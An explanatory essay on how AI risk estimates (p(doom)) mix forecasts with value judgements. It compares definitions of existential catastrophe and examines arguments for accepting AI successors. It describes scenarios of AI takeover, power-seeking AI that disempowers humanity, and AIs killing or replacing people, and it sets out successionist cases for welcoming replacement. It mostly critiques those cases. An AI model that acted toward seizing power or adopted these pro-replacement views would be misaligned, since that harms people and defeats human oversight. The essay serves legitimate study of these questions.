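# Whose values decide whether an AI future counts as a catastrophe

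## What an AI risk number counts

An estimate of AI risk is a probability that artificial intelligence will lead to a disaster, usually human extinction or something similarly grave. Researchers, executives and forecasters state these estimates as percentages, informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Each estimate combines a prediction about what will happen with a judgement that it would be bad, so two people can agree on the prediction but disagree on the judgement.

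Suppose Ruth and Omar each think there is a 30 percent probability that by 2100 a civilisation of conscious AIs will have completely replaced humans. Neither sees any other serious danger from AI. When a survey asks them how likely AI is to end in catastrophe, Ruth answers 30 percent. Omar answers zero, because he thinks of the AIs as heirs who would carry on most of what was valuable in humanity. They already agree about what AI is likely to do, so more technical evidence would not bring their answers together.

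A third person, Lena, thinks replacement will not happen, but she gives 30 percent to a future in which AIs seize power and keep people alive under their rule, which she would call a catastrophe. She and Ruth both report 30 percent, but for different futures. A newspaper that averaged all three answers would print 20 percent, which is not the probability of any particular outcome.

### Events and verdicts

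The difference between Ruth and Omar is easier to describe with two terms, event and verdict. An event is something that happens, described so that people with different values could agree on whether it has happened. A verdict is a person's judgement of how good or bad an event is. "No biological human is alive in 2100" describes an event, while "AI ruins the future" is a verdict, which nobody can check without knowing whose idea of ruin the speaker means.

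A verdict on an event depends on an axiology, the philosophers' word for a view about what makes one outcome better than another. Omar values minds and their experiences, whatever the minds run on. Ruth values humanity itself, and for her happy machines do not make up for its loss. The scorer is the person or group whose axiology is used to judge an event a success or a catastrophe. A scorer's p(doom) is the total probability of all the events that scorer would judge catastrophes. Changing the scorer can therefore change the figure a lot, even if every forecast stays the same.

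Many of the field's terms mix factual claims with value judgments. "Existential catastrophe" means, roughly, the permanent loss of most of the value the future could have held, so applying the term requires a judgment about what is valuable. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also observes that it is not completely clear what the notion amounts to. "Extinction" can involve a value judgment too. Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, distinguishes "terminal" extinction, in which the human species disappears entirely and forever, from "final" extinction, in which it also leaves no worthy successors. Terminal extinction is a factual matter, but final extinction also depends on who decides which successors are worthy. Ruth's 30 percent is her probability of terminal extinction and Omar's zero is his probability of final extinction, though both honestly answered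 a question about "extinction".

An AI risk number also depends on what counts as human extinction. *Various AI doom pathways and how likely they are* describes a scenario in which people get brain implants to compete at work and play, then upload their minds to computers when they are about to die. After a few generations, the uploaded outnumber the living. The essay puts the probability of doom by this pathway at either "virtually certain" or 0 percent, depending on whether humans who evolve into another species have gone extinct.

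Other events are hard to check because there is no agreed test for them. For example, two observers with identical values could look at the same AI civilisation and disagree about whether anyone in it is conscious. Their disagreement is still about fact, so it belongs on the event side, however long it takes to resolve.

### Control and alignment

Scorers disagree most about outcomes in which AI systems end up in charge. Disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's control over its own future, whether or not people survive. It can happen through takeover, in which AI systems gain control that people did not agree to give them, or through handover, in which people deliberately give AI systems lasting control over the direction of society. Replacement means that no biological humans are left and AI systems carry on. A successor is an AI, or a civilisation of AIs, that carries on after humans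 are gone or no longer in charge.

Losing control of AI and dying from it are separate events. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the company's board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. He added, in a passage that appears in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, that in that case "most people could die". A single p(doom) would blur the loss of control he expects with the deaths he considers possible.

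Alignment, the other word in Christiano's sentence, means getting an AI system to try to do what the people responsible for it intend. Whether an AI is aligned doesn't settle whether the outcome is good, because the definition doesn't cover whether those intentions are good or what the combined effect of many people's intentions would be.

Suppose a company's founders want machines to inherit the Earth and build an AI that faithfully carries out the plan. The AI is aligned, but Ruth would be appalled. A similar outcome doesn't require founders with odd ambitions. In *Varieties of doom* (2025), an essay that splits "doom" into seven morally distinct layers, John David Pressman says the scenario he considers most likely requires neither superintelligence nor disobedience. Autonomous weapons become cheaper and deadlier than soldiers, and machine labour becomes cheaper than human labour. States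 with shrinking populations find it sensible to invest in machines, and once they do, a falling birth rate is no longer an emergency. Nothing then stops the decline from continuing towards zero. Every machine in this scenario may be doing exactly what its owner wants. Pressman's comparison with horses makes the ending slightly less bleak. The United States had about 26.5 million horses at their peak around 1920 and still had 6.7 million, a quarter as many, in 2023, long after cars and tractors had replaced them.

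In the reverse case, an AI that a dictator commissions to crush dissent refuses. It is unaligned by the definition above, but most people would be glad of it. Pressman imagines a much harder case, in which AIs trained on human culture, with something like human temperament, kill everyone and go on to colonise the universe. He calls the killing obviously bad and says that deliberately engineering it would be an atrocity. Yet he values the future that follows at 70 percent of what humans could have made of the same universe, a figure he describes as subjective and chosen for the sake of argument. He scores this future very differently from one created by a "paperclipper", the field's stock example of an AI that converts all matter into something pointless, although both begin with the same failure of alignment and the same number of deaths.

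A probability of misalignment is not a probability of catastrophe, and an estimate is easier to use when it keeps its parts separate. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a reply to a book arguing that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, separates some of them. It gives a 2.6 percent chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and about an 8 percent chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. A reader who cares only about misaligned AI can use the first number. But both numbers combine death with disempowerment, so someone who would accept disempowerment but not death can't tell how likely death is.

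### Seven test outcomes

Asking someone which of a set of fixed outcomes count as doom can show what their p(doom) covers. The seven outcomes below are described without value judgments, and differ in who is alive, who is in control, whether the AIs are conscious and how the change came about.

1. *Human control.* People are alive and in control of their societies and their AIs, because they kept the power to correct the AIs or switch them off. The AIs may or may not be conscious.
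2. *Handover with survivors.* People are alive. AIs direct society for good, because people knowingly gave them that power. The AIs may or may not be conscious.
3. *Takeover with survivors.* People are alive. AIs direct society for good, having gained that power without people's agreement. The AIs may or may not be conscious.
4. *Peaceful replacement by conscious AI.* No biological humans are alive, and conscious AIs are in control. People had fewer and fewer children until the last of them died of natural causes.
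5. *Violent replacement by conscious AI.* No biological humans are alive, and conscious AIs are in control. The AIs killed the humans.
6. *Replacement by machines without experience.* No biological humans are alive. Machines are in control, and none of them is conscious. People may have died out, or the machines may have killed them.
7. *A population of digital minds derived from humans.* No biological humans are alive. The minds in control are conscious and run on computers. They began as copies of the brains of people who chose to be copied, or they descend from such copies.

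Several adjacent outcomes on the list differ in a single fact. Someone who accepts the second outcome but rejects the third cares about consent. Someone who accepts the fourth but rejects the fifth objects to the killing but can accept the end of the species. Someone who accepts the fourth but rejects the sixth cares most about experience. The seventh tests whether descent from human minds makes a difference, and people are most likely to find there that they had never decided what "human" meant.

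The first outcome isn't guaranteed to be good either. People who fully control their machines can still use them to run a tyranny, or can fight a nuclear war, so a scorer may reasonably want to know more before approving of that outcome.

### The public attention of September 2026

In January 2024, Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* asked people worried about AI to drop the term, because it could mean the probability that AI kills us within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after someone builds superintelligence, if anyone does, or perhaps ten other things. The readings King spells out differ in their deadlines and conditions, but all of them are about people dying. If the outcome can vary too, the term has many more possible meanings.

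The term then reached a mass audience. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two days later, Forlini (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a very similar resignation post from OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 drew 6.1 million. US senators responded to Coxon's post within about 48 hours. Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

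Much of the post's force came from a reply by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. That figure is unusually clear for an estimate of this kind because it refers to a specific event and has a deadline. Coxon also spoke of human extinction in Axios's *Scoop* (2026) on the resignation, and called the word doom "kind of silly".

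Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The parenthesis extends the claim to anything the speaker considers as bad as extinction. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quoted the sentence without the parenthesis. The same article compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey result of about the same size, although the survey question covered extinction "or similarly severe outcomes" and Hubinger had spoken only of extinction.

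*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction, then lists well-known people's values, including 10 to 25 percent for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But Axios quotes Amodei giving the upper figure as the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could happen without human extinction. Shendruk also gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030, several years earlier than "within the next decade". These are small slips in an article that mainly argues such figures are hunches expressed as percentages, but they show how easily a number gets repeated without its original meaning.

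Axios listed Amodei's 25 percent alongside Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent for extinction and a figure from Elon Musk. It then explained "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, in which people use powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. That explanation covers how a catastrophe might start, but not which outcomes the percentages include.

The Axios explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), published the day after Coxon's post, did better by warning that doom is "in the eye of the beholder", and that some people mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. But its list of estimates, a few lines later, mostly leaves out which of these each person meant.

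Pressman suspects that people run these outcomes together because doing so creates a politically useful illusion of agreement. He may sometimes be right, but haste and short articles are enough to explain what happened in September. A loose number can also be useful. *In partial defence of p(doom)* grants that people mean different things by the term but still values it as a way to start a conversation about why someone holds their beliefs. That works when a conversation follows, but most of the people who saw a percentage on their phones that week had nobody to ask what it covered.

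One remedy from forecasting is to publish estimates only for events that can be checked. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls how Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasters, ties each prediction to an objective measure, sets a deadline and waits. Tetlock now works on the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI causes losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. Ruth, Omar and Lena could all agree on whether that had happened. But a count of deaths would miss a bloodless takeover, or a peaceful replacement in which the last humans die of old age, and those are among the futures on which the three disagree most.

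## Choosing a definition of catastrophe

A definition of catastrophe that worked for Ruth, Omar and Lena would have to cover futures in which nobody dies early. Philosophers have been widening the definition to include such futures for more than twenty years, but each new definition relies on a word, such as "desirable" or "potential", whose meaning depends on who is judging.

### Extinction

The narrowest candidate is the extinction of the human species. Greaves objects that humans will die out eventually, at the latest when the universe can no longer support life, so only an early end can be a catastrophe. She also thinks the species boundary itself doesn't matter. If people evolved so far that biologists gave them a new name, that alone would be no cause for concern. From an impartial point of view, replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe either, so long as the AIs are intelligent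 and sentient (capable of experiences that feel good or bad), the two properties she thinks make humans special. She therefore amends the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

If there were a test for sentience, people with different values could check whether a future meets either definition of catastrophe. But someone must first choose a definition, and that choice is a value judgement. Ruth would keep the human species in the definition, while Omar would accept one that mentions only sentience.

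Defining catastrophe as extinction of either kind also leaves out some terrible futures. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth, prevents rebellion through mass surveillance and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone starves. Under this definition, the eruption counts as the catastrophe and the regime does not, although the regime had already done most of the damage.

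People also disagree about whether extinction would be bad. Totalism, the view that the goodness of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, implies that it would be enormously bad. Greaves notes that the answer is less clear on "person-affecting" views, on which the value of an outcome depends, roughly, on how it affects particular people. Someone who thinks preventing suffering matters much more than promoting happiness may not mind extinction much, and some people think an early end to humanity is desirable because of the harm humans do to animals.

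### Lost potential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the broader concept of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002), defining it as a risk where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted the outcomes into four kinds. A bang is sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life goes on but never develops into "posthumanity", a civilisation that technology has radically transformed. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but achieves only a sliver of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses the things "we value".

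Bostrom conceded that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. He gave the example of the many people alive today who want very much to reach the posthuman world themselves. If "desirable" gives special weight to them, a smooth transition eighty years from now would also be an existential disaster, because almost all of them would have died by then. So would any pause in technology that lasts until the people who voted for it have died. He called this a "profound axiological problem" and left it unsolved.

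In 2013 Nick Bostrom moved the troublesome word "desirable" into his definition of existential risk. He defined it as a risk that threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life too early or to drastically and permanently destroy its potential for "desirable future development".

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, shortened this to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which could happen through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia "with little or no value". Ord dropped the word "desirable", but recognising such a dystopia still requires knowing what is valuable.

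The word "humanity" also needs care. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes a note in which Ord extends it to any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. He puts humanity in the definition because humans are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons. An AI civilisation that could do so would therefore be part of humanity, and humanity's potential could survive the death of every biological human. The essay also notes that an existential catastrophe might turn out not to be very bad if humanity died out and an unrelated intelligent species later evolved on Earth, or aliens settled our part of the universe.

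### Expected value and hindsight

Suppose the totalitarian regime leaves people a slight chance of escape. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that Bostrom's definition handles this case poorly. The takeover seems to be a clear example of an existential catastrophe, but if people do escape, the loss was not permanent, as his definition requires. They instead define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. By "value" they mean whatever we care about, so the word has the same role as "desirable" in Bostrom's definition.

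One could instead define a catastrophe by how much value an event actually destroyed. Greaves thinks this after-the-fact definition is reasonable but has strange results. Helping a stranger across the road causes tiny delays that change who meets whom and which children are born. If a descendant of one of those children founds a permanent dictatorship, then by this definition helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. And people living under a new dictatorship could never be sure that an existential catastrophe had happened, because the regime might still fall.

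With a before-the-fact definition, what matters is how an event changes reasonable expectations. In simplified notation, Greaves's condition for an event C to be an existential catastrophe is:

E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

E(now) is the expected value of the future given present evidence, E(C) is its expected value if C happens, and E(X) is its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The threshold α is the "large fraction". Greaves suggests 90 percent but thinks 50 percent would also be reasonable.

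The choice of definition can change an AI risk estimate a great deal, even when the scorer's forecasts and values stay the same. Suppose a scorer puts the expected value of the future at 100 today and at zero after immediate extinction. She thinks that if AIs replace humanity, there is a 40 percent chance that they will be conscious and create a future worth 90, and a 60 percent chance that they will feel nothing and the future will be worth zero. The expected value after replacement is then 36, a loss of 64 percent. If she gives replacement a 30 percent probability and sees no other danger, her probability of existential catastrophe is 30 percent with the lower threshold and zero with the higher one. If the definition instead depends on how the future actually turns out, only replacement by unconscious AIs counts, and her probability is 18 percent.

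The definition also depends on what "if C happens" means. Greaves describes a dictatorship that powerful AI has made permanent, though only the inner circle knows it. Everyone else rationally remains hopeful until they find out. Under conditioning, which treats an event as news and updates every belief on it, the discovery is an existential catastrophe because expectations collapse. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which counts only what the event would bring about. The discovery doesn't change the regime, so on this method the catastrophe happened at the takeover. The choice matters for forecasts with a deadline, since the takeover might come in 2040 and the discovery in 2060.

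Greaves concludes that the sensible reading of "potential" is also expected value. If it meant the value of the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of being overthrown would leave humanity's potential intact. If it meant what humanity could expect by acting as well as possible, the definition would leave out futures that are terrible because people act badly. She would also require the loss to be permanent, which excludes a case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century and life then returns to normal. A scorer who cares above all about suffering might well object to that exclusion.

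### From disempowerment to catastrophe

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, keeps the event and the verdict apart. His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and he gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform people at tasks that confer power, make plans, and understand what power would do for those plans.
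2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

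Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5 percent in April 2021, and he raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022. His first five premises concern events, while the sixth is a judgment that the outcome would be a catastrophe. He uses Ord's definition for the sixth premise, which is one of the two he discusses most briefly. He assumes that people want to avoid being disempowered by AI systems they can't control, but not that humans should always keep power.

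The sixth premise needs its own defence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three notions of disempowerment and argues that many of these could fall well short of existential catastrophe. It adds that a leading theorem about power-seeking uses none of the three. In that theorem, power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, which an agent might want purely to help humanity. Lena, who regards life under AI rule as a catastrophe, would accept the sixth premise at once, but someone who cared only about human survival might accept the first five and reject the sixth.

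### The definitions applied to the seven outcomes

In the table below, "yes" means the outcome is a catastrophe under the definition. Italics mark a cell that can't be filled without a further judgement, usually an axiology, and show the word that makes that judgement necessary. The last column covers only the kind of catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument, and assumes that any AIs that seized power or killed people did so because of flaws in their objectives.

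| Outcome | Human species extinct | Intelligent, sentient life extinct | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord | Greaves | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human control | No | No | *desirable* | *potential* | *value* | No |
| 2. Handover with survivors | No | No | *desirable* | *potential* | *value* | No |
| 3. Takeover with survivors | No | No | *desirable* | *potential* | *value* | *potential* |
| 4. Peaceful replacement by conscious AI | Yes | No | *desirable* | *humanity*, *potential* | *value* | No if people consented; otherwise *humanity*, *potential* |
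| 5. Violent replacement by conscious AI | Yes | No | *desirable* | *humanity*, *potential* | *value* | *humanity*, *potential* |
| 6. Replacement by machines without experience | Yes | Yes | *desirable* | *humanity*, *potential* | *value* | No if people consented; otherwise *humanity*, *potential* |
| 7. Digital minds derived from humans | Yes | No | *desirable* | *potential* | *value* | *humanity* |

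Only the two extinction columns can be filled in from the facts alone, and they differ on outcomes 4, 5 and 7. Under the definitions of Bostrom, Ord and Greaves, even human control might be a catastrophe, because people could use it to lock in a tyranny. Replacement by machines without conscious experience might not be one, because, as Greaves mentions in a footnote, such machines might go on to create large numbers of happy beings of some other kind.

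More surprisingly, the entries for peaceful and violent replacement are identical in the columns for Bostrom, Ord and Greaves. Greaves observes that when people call early extinction or a permanent dictatorship an existential catastrophe, they are thinking mainly of its effects over the whole future. The murder of eight billion people might be a tiny part of the total effect over millions of years. Anyone who could accept peaceful replacement but would call violent replacement a catastrophe needs a theory of value in which killing itself counts heavily, or a second category for atrocities.

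### Who counts as "us"

The entry "humanity" raises a partly metaphysical question. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli asks what kind of thing a human person is and compares two families of answers. Each of us is a biological organism according to animalism, and a mind or self that the organism normally sustains according to the psychological approach. Brain transplants illustrate the difference. Many people feel that they would go with their working brain if a surgeon moved it into another body, which suggests that they identify with their minds.

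If animalism is true, a digital mind cannot be one of us, however much it remembers or feels. Outcome 7 is then our extinction, even if every person on Earth chose to be copied. An animalist can extend "us" to later biological species descended from ours, but not to machines. Sauchelli imagines an environmental disaster that people survive only by gradually replacing everything except the upper parts of their brains with artificial parts. The animalist has to call this extinction even if the replacement succeeds, and Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree.

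The psychological approach leaves room for some digital minds, depending on what minds require. If human-like consciousness needs living tissue, computers are excluded. But if mental states depend only on the role they play, and any suitable material will do, an AI with the right kind of consciousness and mental continuity could be one of us. Its survival could then mean that "we" had survived, even if *Homo sapiens* had not. The approach also implies that, if continuous memory is essential to us, an event that wiped everyone's memory would end us without killing any organism.

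Sauchelli is not convinced that the relevant kind of digital consciousness is possible, and so doubts that any present AI system is one of us. But something can have moral standing without being one of us, as some animals plausibly do.

These theories are meant to explain what we are, but a scorer may care about something else. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Sauchelli discusses, defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", partly because it may matter to us that human bodies continue to exist. Sauchelli replies that she needs to explain why such kinship should guide our choices. Ruth might answer that caring about one's own kind needs no deeper reason. *‘Humanity’* also quotes another philosopher, Frick, on the opposite case, in which the species survives but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost.

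### The solar system and the remaining galaxies

Suppose AIs take control of space but leave humanity the solar system. Nobody is killed or mistreated, and people live there in peace and comfort for as long as the sun can support them. But humans can never settle anywhere else, and the AIs use the rest of space for their own purposes.

A civilisation starting from Earth could perhaps reach four billion galaxies. If each has a hundred billion stars, humanity would keep one star in roughly 400 billion billion. If value grows in proportion to the number of stars that support good lives, and the AIs do nothing valuable with the others, nearly all the potential is lost. This is an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, even if a loss must reach 99.999 percent to count as "drastic".

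Yet many people would not call this future doom, because they compare it with the present, and their descendants in it are safer and richer than anyone alive today. Galaxies that nobody has visited don't feel to them like something to lose. A totalist will reply that the loss falls on the vast number of people who could have lived there. Whether failing to create happy people is a loss at all is one of the oldest disputes in population ethics, and it can't be settled by forecasting.

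The two definitions can produce very different probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives 15 percent to extinction, 75 percent to the solar-system outcome and 10 percent to a future in which humanity settles the galaxies. She could honestly report both a p(doom) of 15 percent and a 90 percent probability of existential catastrophe. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp object to the field's habit of defining existential risk by the loss of very large amounts of value instead of by human extinction, and they attribute it to a "Techno-Utopian Approach". The example gives their objection some support, because the solar-system outcome counts as a catastrophe only in light of an ambition to settle the galaxies, which many of the people at risk may not share.

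But Bostrom's wording allows a different answer. His definition concerns Earth-originating intelligent life, which includes AIs that people built. If the AIs fill the galaxies with something worthwhile, most of that life's potential survives. Whether the outcome counts as a catastrophe therefore depends on how much value the AIs would create.

In this case, lost potential also differs from lost expected value. Suppose someone is certain that humans would never have left the solar system, because the journey would cost too much. In her view, the AIs have taken nothing that humanity would have used, so the expected loss is zero. But if "potential" means the best possible future, humanity has still lost almost all of it. The expected loss is zero only if she is completely certain, because for a totalist even a 1 percent chance of settling the galaxies would outweigh everything that could happen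 around one star.

### Matching the definition to its use

Extinction is probably the best definition of catastrophe for a poll or a newspaper. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who devised a subtler definition, still recommend the term "extinction risk" wherever it fits, because everyone understands it. The definition does need to state whether uploaded minds or AI successors count as survivors.

Definitions based on potential are better suited to a research field that wants one name for every way the long-term future could go permanently wrong, including ways nobody has thought of yet. They are short, and colleagues with similar values can use them without much confusion. But people with other values will interpret a figure based on these definitions according to their own idea of humanity's potential.

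Expected value is more useful to a donor deciding how to spend a budget. It gives the donor a way to compare a programme that halves the chance of a dictatorship with one that makes dictatorships easier to escape. But the donor has to state an axiology, a theory of what is valuable, and also a threshold for "catastrophe" if the results use that word.

Greaves considers whether a purely descriptive definition would help people who disagree about values. They would then agree on which events were existential catastrophes but disagree on how bad those were. With an evaluative definition, they would agree that existential catastrophes were very bad but disagree on which events counted. She finds neither clearly better for discussion. A descriptive definition does have a practical advantage for published risk estimates, because readers can judge a described event for themselves but can't work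 out from someone else's verdict which event was judged. Carlsmith's layout offers much of that advantage while keeping the larger concept, because a reader who disagrees with him about disempowerment can keep his first five probabilities and replace the sixth.

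## The case for accepting AI successors

Omar thinks of conscious AIs as humanity's heirs, so he would give a low probability to Carlsmith's sixth premise, the claim that losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe. Some roboticists, philosophers and technologists share his view, usually called successionism, that replacement by suitable AI would be acceptable or good.

Successionists want different things. Some would permit AI to replace humanity but see no need to bring it about. Others would welcome replacement because they think it would make the future better. Others would hasten it; they want to build the successors sooner, or they object when people try to slow the work down. None of them considers peaceful replacement a catastrophe, so they would all leave it out of their p(doom), and no one can tell from that number which of them would support a pause in AI development.

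### AIs as descendants

In 1987 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that machines would grow into entities beyond anything we know, "in whom we can take pride" when they call themselves our descendants. Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*, describes how well that vision went down in the young technology industry. Moravec called such machines "mind children", which was also the title of his 1988 book. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quotes him describing them as "ourselves in more potent form". His argument runs roughly as follows:

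1. Parents don't think it a tragedy when their children surpass them, outlive them and inherit the world.
2. AIs that people build and teach are humanity's children in the way that matters.
3. Therefore humanity shouldn't think it a tragedy when AIs surpass it, outlive it and inherit the world.

If AIs are like our children in a way that matters, the likeness can't be genetic. Upbringing is a better basis for the comparison, and it is the one used by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). In a remark that Kulveit quotes, Sutton says we don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled. We guide and teach them, and in the end "they grow into their own beings". But parents can safely let go because a human infant is born with most of human nature, including a capacity for affection that no parent had to design, whereas an AI has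 whatever dispositions its training produced.

A successionist can answer that AIs are trained on human writing. At a gathering in New York in September 2025, a researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if humans didn't survive, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. "I'm okay with it," he said cheerfully, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). This argument makes the second premise plausible for an AI that has kept something of human culture and feeling, but it supports that premise much less for a machine that learned to predict human writing and cares about none of it.

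The first premise has a weakness too. Parents would die whether or not they had children, and they would feel differently about heirs who hastened their deaths. Kulveit also objects that most people want their own children to inherit the future. Creating AI descendants is like adopting another child, but letting them replace humanity is like disinheriting the children one already has in the adopted child's favour.

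The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that making such beings could give our own lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would then continue in the universe after we die. Artificial offspring could exist alongside human children rather than replace them. They would matter most, he argues, if humanity were going to die out anyway, which is a reason to have them as insurance.

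### New machines or digital humans

Moravec also expected people to transfer their own minds into machines, which is a different future from one in which machines take over from people. Torres (2026) separates the two in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*. In one, people build new, autonomous superintelligences that displace us like an invasive species on an island. If the machines are conscious, this is replacement by conscious AI, whether peaceful or violent. In the other, humans become digital by merging with machines or uploading their minds. This creates a population of digital minds derived from humans, so the beings in charge are transformed versions of us.

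People can accept one of these futures and reject the other. Someone who longs to upload her mind may be horrified at being replaced by a machine with no human past. Vox found both camps at the New York gathering. Some guests were transhumanists who hoped to keep a version of humanity going on better hardware, while others wanted descendants that leave humanity behind altogether. A biologist there proposed that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control both its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group of people to make it through.

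Torres calls both camps "pro-extinctionist", including people who have never said that the species should die out. Torres's reasoning separates two steps, creating or becoming a new posthuman species and then letting it replace humanity. People who accept the first step but reject the second hold what Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres thinks this view is hopeless because posthumans would have no reason to keep useless humans who use up valuable resources.

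Torres's forecast may be a good one, though posthumans who valued their origins might behave differently. Torres includes Dario Amodei because of passages about longer lives, enhanced biology and digital minds, while granting that Amodei would probably never say in public that humans should die out. But Amodei may not share Torres's forecast. If he expects coexistence, he has approved of coexistence, even if his prediction turns out to be wrong.

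### Succession as the next step of evolution

Sutton has also argued, in talks and interviews, that succession can't be avoided. He gave the argument in four steps to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025:

1. Nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents gain resources and power.
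5. Therefore power will pass to AIs, or to humans whom AI has augmented.

Every line here is a prediction that a reader can dispute. Stopping or slowing AI wouldn't require all of humanity to agree, since few organisations can build the most advanced systems. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown among those companies, and Wright reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the idea. So these leaders don't seem to think the pace of AI development is inevitable. But Donald Trump dismissed the proposal as a "SICK conspiracy" that would benefit China, which is the kind of disagreement Sutton's first premise describes. Wright thinks the familiar warning that a rival will build superintelligence first also rests on the assumption that it will arrive.

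Even if the prediction is right, it doesn't follow that succession would be good. Everyone now alive will die, but that doesn't mean doctors should stop treating people. Sutton or anyone else needs another premise to get from "will happen" to "should happen".

One argument for accepting AI successors is that evolution tends to produce better things. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, recounts a popular version from the physicist Max Tegmark, who divides life into three stages. Genes largely determine what insects and trees do. Humans can also learn and pass on knowledge, but are stuck with their bodies. Machines could redesign both their software and their hardware. Shapiro no longer believes that machines are the next step, but still finds the picture compelling as a description of what matter can do. Greater flexibility doesn't make a machine good,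 however, because a machine that can redesign itself completely can also make itself a torturer.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) puts the idea in terms of physics. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, wrote that futures are more likely if matter in them captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. He wants to help this process along, and has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Even if he is right about the physics, the principle only explains which arrangements of matter become common. It isn't a test of which are worth having, since a forest fire also turns a great deal of free energy into entropy.

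The other candidate is that resisting the inevitable is pointless. This is stronger, because people who can't prevent something may still be able to choose its form. Sutton has urged people to prepare for succession for roughly this reason. But this is now an argument for steering succession, and much of it can still be steered. Sutton's conclusion covers both AIs and augmented humans, and Ruth may care very much which of them the successors are. The date matters too, because replacement in 2300 instead of 2100 would mean two more centuries of human lives.

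Inevitability is an odd reason for haste. Kulveit quotes an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution ourselves or wait for others to start it. If others will start it anyway, hurrying mainly changes when it starts and who is in charge. Anyone who wants to hurry therefore has to show that an earlier date is better, or that they would make better successors than their rivals would.

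### Musk's "biological bootloader"

A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and loads its operating system. In August 2014 Musk posted that he hoped humanity was not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was unfortunately becoming more probable. In April 2025 he repeated the prediction without the word "unfortunately". On October 5, 2026, he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

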